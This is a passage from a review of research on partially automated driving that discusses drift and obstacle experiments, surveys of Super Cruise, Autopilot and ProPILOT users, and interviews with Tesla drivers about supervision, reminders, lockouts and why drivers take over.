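Drivers did much better in an experiment by BMW on highways around Phoenix, Arizona. Witt, Raisch and colleagues, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, tested 20 people, eight who regularly used partial automation and 12 who had never used it. Each drove a modified car hands-free at about 65 to 70 mph. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat, who had separate pedals, could make the car drift towards the hard shoulder. The first drift came with an urgent request to take over, and the second came without warning.

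All 18 drivers with usable video put their hands on the wheel and steered back 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the drift began. The safety driver never had to act first, although some drivers steered so hard that the safety driver helped to steady the car. Several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel.

Drivers responded faster with the warning. The fixed order probably makes the unwarned responses look better than they should, because every driver had already been through one drift and was likely to watch the steering more closely afterwards.

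The bigger limit is that the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and the shoulder was clear. Witt and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether an attentive driver can control the error. The result is useful for designing a car's steering limits, but it can't show how often drivers are attentive enough to do so.

The interviews fit Volvo's explanation less well. Eight of the 18 drivers thought the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving. Four thought they didn't have to watch the road all the time, and four thought the car would always warn them early if they had to intervene. All of them caught the drifts. If believing that the car is in charge stops people from acting, these drivers should have been slow to respond.

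The difference probably arises because drivers can see and feel the car heading for the shoulder, whereas a car approaching a rubbish bag behaves the same way whether it is about to steer round the bag or hasn't detected it. By the time the driver can tell, there may be a second left. A mistaken belief about what the car can do is therefore much more dangerous with an obstacle than with a drift.

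But halfway through Volvo's second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers let it. That lane was empty, the drift was slow, and the car eventually returned by itself. The Phoenix drivers, by contrast, were on a real highway with a concrete wall or crash barrier beyond the shoulder. Witt and colleagues report that in a follow-up study, drivers reacted even faster when the car drifted towards something close by. The sense of danger seems to matter a lot, and drivers feel less of it on a test track.

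Other researchers are less optimistic about unwarned failures. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study, concludes that drivers are generally unsuited to noticing a malfunction by comparing what the car does with what it should do. It recommends warning them at least 1.74 seconds before a bend the car may not manage, which it gives as the upper limit for a steering reaction. Every driver in Phoenix reacted faster than that, but they had been chosen because they were attentive at that moment.

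### Testing the timing of reminders

Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) varied the timing of reminders in a test-track experiment for the US government, described in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*. Participants used a prototype Cadillac with a tablet computer to distract them. Some had prompts set at two seconds, some at seven seconds and others had none. The researchers tracked how much participants monitored the road over repeated sessions, and also made the car drift out of its lane, with and without an alert. Across the project's three experiments, the most effective ways of handing back control included something other than a visual message, which supports the usual practice of adding sound or vibration when a driver ignores an icon.

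Two members of that team studied the subject again in Atwood, Guo and Blanco (2019), *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles*. Research on such prompts is relevant to whether drivers learn when to look up, which the Autopilot recordings did not settle.

Researchers could test this directly by giving one group reminders after a fixed interval and another group reminders after an interval that varies around the same average. If drivers learn the timing, the first group's off-road glances should mostly end just before a reminder is due, while the second group's should not. Researchers could then stage a lane drift at the end to see whether drivers who had learned to avoid the reminders were worse at catching a failure.

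Recent work has focused more on warnings that call for immediate action. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers using hands-on Level 2 automation steered sooner and took over more smoothly when a warning sound indicated a direction. Sounds that pointed towards the free lane worked slightly better than the other directional sounds. An attention reminder can't indicate where to steer, since it comes when the monitor detects a lapse, not when the car detects a hazard. It can get the driver to look up, but the driver still has to work out whether anything is wrong.

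### Short drives and staged obstacles

Half an hour on an empty track, with observers in the back seat, is very different from commuting. The Volvo participants knew they were in a study and could assume that nobody would let them get hurt. Some of those who hit the bag said that the test was controlled and that hitting it would probably not have been dangerous, and two said they had decided not to intervene. Few people would make that decision on a motorway, so the 28% is not an estimate of how many drivers would hit a real obstacle.

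The car's unusual reliability may also have inflated it. Production cars wander in the lane and brake for no reason, which reminds drivers that they have to supervise. *Driver Engagement* (Roig-Lafon and Deiana, 2023) ran a similar test with production cars. Its 39 participants drove either a Volkswagen Golf or a Tesla Model 3 behind a lead car at about 60 km/h for half an hour, until the lead car swerved 15 metres before a dummy car. When they began to steer, 45% of the Golf drivers and 60% of the Tesla drivers were less than 1.5 seconds from hitting the dummy, which the researchers treat as the critical limit.

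Those shares don't count crashes, and the limit was hard to meet, so they aren't necessarily worse than Volvo's. If the participants' car was following about 1.5 seconds behind, it was about 2.5 seconds from the dummy when the lead car swerved. To meet the limit, the driver had about one second to notice the dummy and start steering. If the participants were split evenly between the two cars tested, the difference between the cars' shares amounts to only about three people.

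Longer use could make drivers either more ready to act or less ready. In Phoenix, only one of the seven regular users interviewed thought that the system was responsible for the driving, compared with seven of the 11 newcomers. Experience may have corrected the regular users' beliefs, or people who understand the system may be more likely to keep using it. The Volvo drivers' half hour without a fault, about 22 miles at 70 km/h, was not especially long, since Super Cruise drivers on real highways got a request to take over only about once in that distance. Each request might remind drivers that the car has limits. It might also lead them to expect a request whenever they need to act, a belief that makes an undetected obstacle so dangerous.

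What people are told about the car could matter too. In an NHTSA-sponsored experiment on drivers' expectations, 96 people drove Level 2 cars of differing ability after training that either matched the car or did not. In Volvo's experiment, drivers took a class that named the hazard they were about to meet, but the crash rate was still 27%. Watching the car get everything right for half an hour seems to have influenced them more than the class did.

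## What drivers say about reminders and about ending the automation

Surveys and interviews are the main evidence on why drivers look away and why they end the automation, because cameras can't record beliefs or intentions. The Volvo researchers blamed most of the crashes they studied on drivers who expected the car to act, and they learned of that expectation by asking the drivers. Many regular users say looking away is safe while the automation is on. Most also approve of reminders, although only a minority say reminders have changed their behavior.

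### What regular users do and what they think is safe

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports a phone and online survey of 604 people in the United States, conducted between January and November 2021. All regularly used Super Cruise (200 people), Autopilot (202) or ProPILOT Assist (202), a hands-on system from Nissan and Infiniti. The table shows the share who did each activity at least sometimes while driving and the share who considered it safe with the system on.

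| Activity and system | Do it with the system off | Do it with the system on | Consider it safe with the system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting, Super Cruise | 14% | 49% | 60% |
| Texting, Autopilot | 18% | 44% | 32% |
| Texting, ProPILOT Assist | 10% | 19% | 14% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds, Super Cruise | 12% | 54% | 76% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds, Autopilot | 19% | 44% | 36% |
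| Looking away for more than a few seconds, ProPILOT Assist | 10% | 22% | 27% |
| Both hands off for more than a few seconds, Super Cruise | 5% | 44% | 52% |
| Both hands off for more than a few seconds, Autopilot | 14% | 40% | 29% |
| Both hands off for more than a few seconds, ProPILOT Assist | 8% | 15% | 8% |

More Super Cruise users believed texting was safe than actually texted, so that mistaken belief could account for much of their texting. Among Autopilot users, 44% texted but only 32% considered it safe, so at least 12% texted without considering it safe. Explaining the system's limits better might change some Super Cruise users' habits, but it would do little to stop Autopilot users who text despite doubting that it is safe.

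Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of each system from differences among the three groups of owners. About 61% of the Super Cruise users were 55 or older, for example, compared with 31% of the Autopilot users. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), a summary of the survey, also points to marketing, such as Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song.

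The increase in texting looks much larger in the survey than in the recordings of Salt Lake City commuters, who texted about as much with automation as on their assigned days without it. One likely reason is that the survey didn't compare texting with and without automation on the same roads. It also measures how many people text rather than how much time they spend texting, so someone who sends one message a week may count the same as someone who texts throughout the commute.

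Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Among Super Cruise users, 38% said they groomed themselves at least sometimes with the system on and 9% said they did with it off, so at least 29% must do it more often with the system on. But when Mueller and colleagues asked directly what people did more often, only 11% named grooming. Also, 6% of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off. A few may have meant nodding off on a long drive, but others probably answered carelessly, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

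Mueller and colleagues also asked whether people were comfortable letting the car drive without having to watch the road. 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said yes. People can be comfortable with the idea without doing it, so IIHS's headline goes further than the answers support. Most of those who said yes had free-flowing highways in mind, but about half of the Autopilot users who said yes, or a fifth of all Autopilot users, included major roads with traffic lights.

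### Approval of reminders

Most users were familiar with reminders (90% of Super Cruise users, 84% of Autopilot users and 62% of ProPILOT Assist users). Only about a fifth of the people who had received one were at least somewhat annoyed by it. In each group, 56% or 57% considered reminders extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention.

Fewer people reported an effect on themselves. Of those who had received reminders, 73% to 82% had been doing something other than driving at the time. Mueller and colleagues asked them what had changed since.

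| Change in those activities after reminders | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less often | 7% | 36% | 34% |
| More often | 10% | 19% | 10% |

These answers are consistent with the approval, because the question about helpfulness was about drivers in general. People may welcome reminders as a safeguard for others, or for themselves in case they doze off, without wanting to put down their phones. The drivers who now do these things more often may have learned how long they have before the alerts escalate, as Mueller and colleagues suggest. They may also feel safer looking away because they expect the car to alert them. In the Autopilot recordings, drivers spent almost as much time on other activities after a reminder as before it, which fits the modest effects better than the approval.

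The survey probably understates how much the reminders annoy drivers, because it excluded 256 people who never or almost never used their system. Anyone who had stopped using it because of the reminders would be in that group.

The survey of Subaru owners by Cox and colleagues suggests how such people might answer, because it included owners who used the camera monitor sometimes or never. Among these, 67% called the alerts annoying, compared with 41% of owners who usually had the monitor on. Owners who had turned it off in their settings most often said the reason was too many alerts, which suggests that some of the people the monitor could have helped most had stopped using it.

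Of the Subaru owners, 78% agreed that the alerts help drivers pay attention, and 70% wanted the system on their next car. But only 43% of those who used it said that they looked away from the road less. The 87% who drove with it on most or all of the time may not all have approved of it, because the monitor usually turns itself back on whenever the car starts. More than two-thirds of the owners were over 60. Younger drivers tend to be more distracted, so they would probably get more alerts and like them less.

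### Lockouts that drivers misunderstand

Among Super Cruise users, 44% said the system had at some point switched off and not let them turn it back on, as did 39% of Autopilot users. Some of these lockouts were not for inattention, since twenty people gave Mueller and colleagues explanations such as bad weather, a lost connection or their own steering. In interviews, Tesla drivers told Nordhoff and De Winter that they had exceeded Autopilot's maximum speed, often to pass a truck, and lost the system until they parked. The number of drivers who report a lockout is therefore a poor measure of how many ignored their reminders.

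Others blamed themselves. Thirty-three Super Cruise users and 15 Autopilot users said they had been distracted or inattentive, and two Super Cruise users said they had let go of the wheel to pick up food they had dropped. Nine Autopilot users said that their hands had been on the wheel but the sensor had missed them. This supports the more innocent explanation of the lockouts in the Autopilot recordings, that drivers thought they were already doing what the car required, although drivers who have just lost the system also have a motive to blame the sensor.

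Experience seems to make people less enthusiastic about lockouts. After Mueller and colleagues explained the feature, 43% of Autopilot users called it extremely helpful, but only 32% of those who said they had experienced a lockout did. Just over half of those with experience of one were at least somewhat annoyed by it, a far larger share than for reminders. That is not necessarily a flaw, because a lockout has to bother drivers to deter them.

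### Why drivers say they take over

Nordhoff and De Winter asked 103 Tesla drivers why they end the automation. All used Autopilot, and 82% also had Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an early version of Tesla's system for city streets as well as highways.

FSD Beta users often took over before anything had gone wrong. One pressed the accelerator during left turns across traffic because they didn't want to risk the car going through the gap too slowly. Others ended the automation because it didn't drive like a person, such as when it hesitated at a stop sign or jerked the wheel for no visible reason. Nobody can tell how many of these takeovers were necessary, because nobody saw what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened.

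Drivers also commonly turned the system off because of other people. Some did so because a passenger disliked it, or because they feared angering the driver behind. Several were embarrassed, including one who worried that other motorists would think they were drunk or texting. Video of such a takeover would show a driver pressing the brake on an apparently easy stretch of road.

These accounts sound far more dramatic than the recorded takeovers, which drivers mostly made for routine manoeuvres. Much of the difference comes from which system the drivers used. Nordhoff and De Winter associate anticipated failure, frustration and embarrassment only with FSD Beta. Drivers' reasons for ending Autopilot include bad weather, sharp curves, passing a slower car and wanting to drive, which are closer to the reasons for the recorded takeovers. Memory probably adds to the difference, because drivers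 are more likely to remember the car accelerating towards a moving train than a routine motorway exit.

Some drivers confirmed that they had accidentally ended the automation while nudging the wheel so the sensor would detect their hands, sometimes mid-curve. The car's log would record this as a driver-initiated disengagement, although the driver had wanted to keep the automation on.

The effort of restarting the system may also discourage drivers from helping to steer. In a 2024 survey of 1,260 regular users, IIHS showed videos of a car coming up behind a pickup whose trailer was weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of Ford and Nissan systems, which stay on when the driver steers within the lane, were 48% less likely than GM and Tesla owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The two groups gave similar answers for an empty road. Each group included a hands-free and a hands-on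 system, so whether a system allows hands-free driving does not easily explain the difference. But the owners were only saying what they would do in the situation shown, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Most owners in that survey thought their system would stay on if they steered within the lane, whether or not it actually would. Their stated intentions therefore varied more with how the car worked than with how they thought it worked. Habit could explain this. A driver who has restarted Autopilot many times may have become reluctant to steer without putting the reason into words.

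### Relaxed with Autopilot, tense with FSD Beta

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) draws on the same 103 interviews for evidence on supervision. With Autopilot on, 46 people described complacency, mainly taking their eyes off the road, and 15 described letting their minds wander or nodding off. One was comfortable looking away for 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email, but had also read while driving an ordinary car. Another spoke of going 44 miles without looking up, which is probably an exaggeration.

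Many interviewees held the wheel mainly because the sensor required it. One kept a hand there "just enough to satisfy the torquing requirement." Another had nodded off with both hands on the wheel and thought the car had not detected it, because the sensor still registered the hands. Twenty-one people drove hands-free for longer than Autopilot permits, and some feigned attention to do so. Nordhoff and colleagues regard this as a knowing violation rather than a misunderstanding.

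A few people in the survey also admitted to tricking the monitor. Recordings are unlikely to show how common this is, because people who volunteer to drive a borrowed car fitted with cameras have good reason not to try it. Anonymous surveys may give a better estimate, although some people still won't admit it.

Many of the same drivers said they behaved quite differently with FSD Beta, gripping the wheel, keeping a foot near the pedals and hardly daring to look away. One had taken control 43 times in an 11-mile round trip. Some drivers turned FSD Beta off when they were tired because it demanded too much attention, while others relied on Autopilot because they were tired.

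The contrast suggests that frequent, visible mistakes are better than reminders at keeping drivers supervising, which fits the Volvo finding that drivers who doubted the car avoided the obstacle. But other factors may have contributed. FSD Beta users often drove on city streets, where anyone would watch more closely, and many saw themselves as testers. Some also worried about losing access, because the car gave them a "strike" when the camera system classified them as inattentive.

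### Feeling more aware while looking away more

Of the 103 interviewees, 47 said Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings. But in the MIT recordings, Tesla owners looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. Nordhoff and colleagues don't report how many of the 47 interviewees also described complacency.

Drivers' accounts and glance data can conflict even when drivers answer honestly. Drivers who no longer have to keep the car in its lane can watch the traffic beside them, and one interviewee passed the time counting how many other drivers were using their phones. A coder who counts only the road ahead as on-road would record those looks as off-road glances. This can't fully explain the conflict, because the MIT team also found fewer mirror checks and other driving-related glances with Autopilot on.

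Drivers may also judge their attention by their typical glance and overlook the minority of very long ones that the MIT team found. Most long glances lead to nothing that would correct this impression. If Autopilot brakes for a car ahead while the driver is reading, the driver may never learn that they missed anything. One interviewee found out when the car ran over a block of Styrofoam during a conversation.

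Easier driving could add to the feeling. Seventy-three interviewees said that Autopilot reduced their workload, and someone who arrives less tired may conclude that they were more alert. They may be right about long drives, when they would otherwise be steering by hand while exhausted. Awareness also includes predicting what will happen next, and Nordhoff and colleagues did not separate this from noticing and understanding. A driver could notice more of the surrounding cars and still wrongly predict what their own car will do.

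To find out which explanation matters most, researchers could ask drivers in a recorded study to rate their attention after each trip, then compare the ratings with the coded glances. The AAA Foundation's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a survey of 3,466 drivers, made a similar comparison for knowledge. People who had bought their cars new rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control and lane centring higher than buyers of used cars did. When the researchers tested both groups, they found no difference in understanding, and neither group fully understood the systems.

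The Tesla interviewees are also an unusual group. Tesla first gave FSD Beta to selected owners, such as presidents of owners' clubs, and then to drivers with high safety scores. The researchers recruited through online forums, and 91% of the people they interviewed were men. Such enthusiasts may be more inclined than most owners to test the car's limits and to praise it. The interviews show that some drivers feign attention or fall asleep with Autopilot on, but the counts, 21 and 15 out of 103 volunteers, can't be used to estimate how common these behaviors are among owners.
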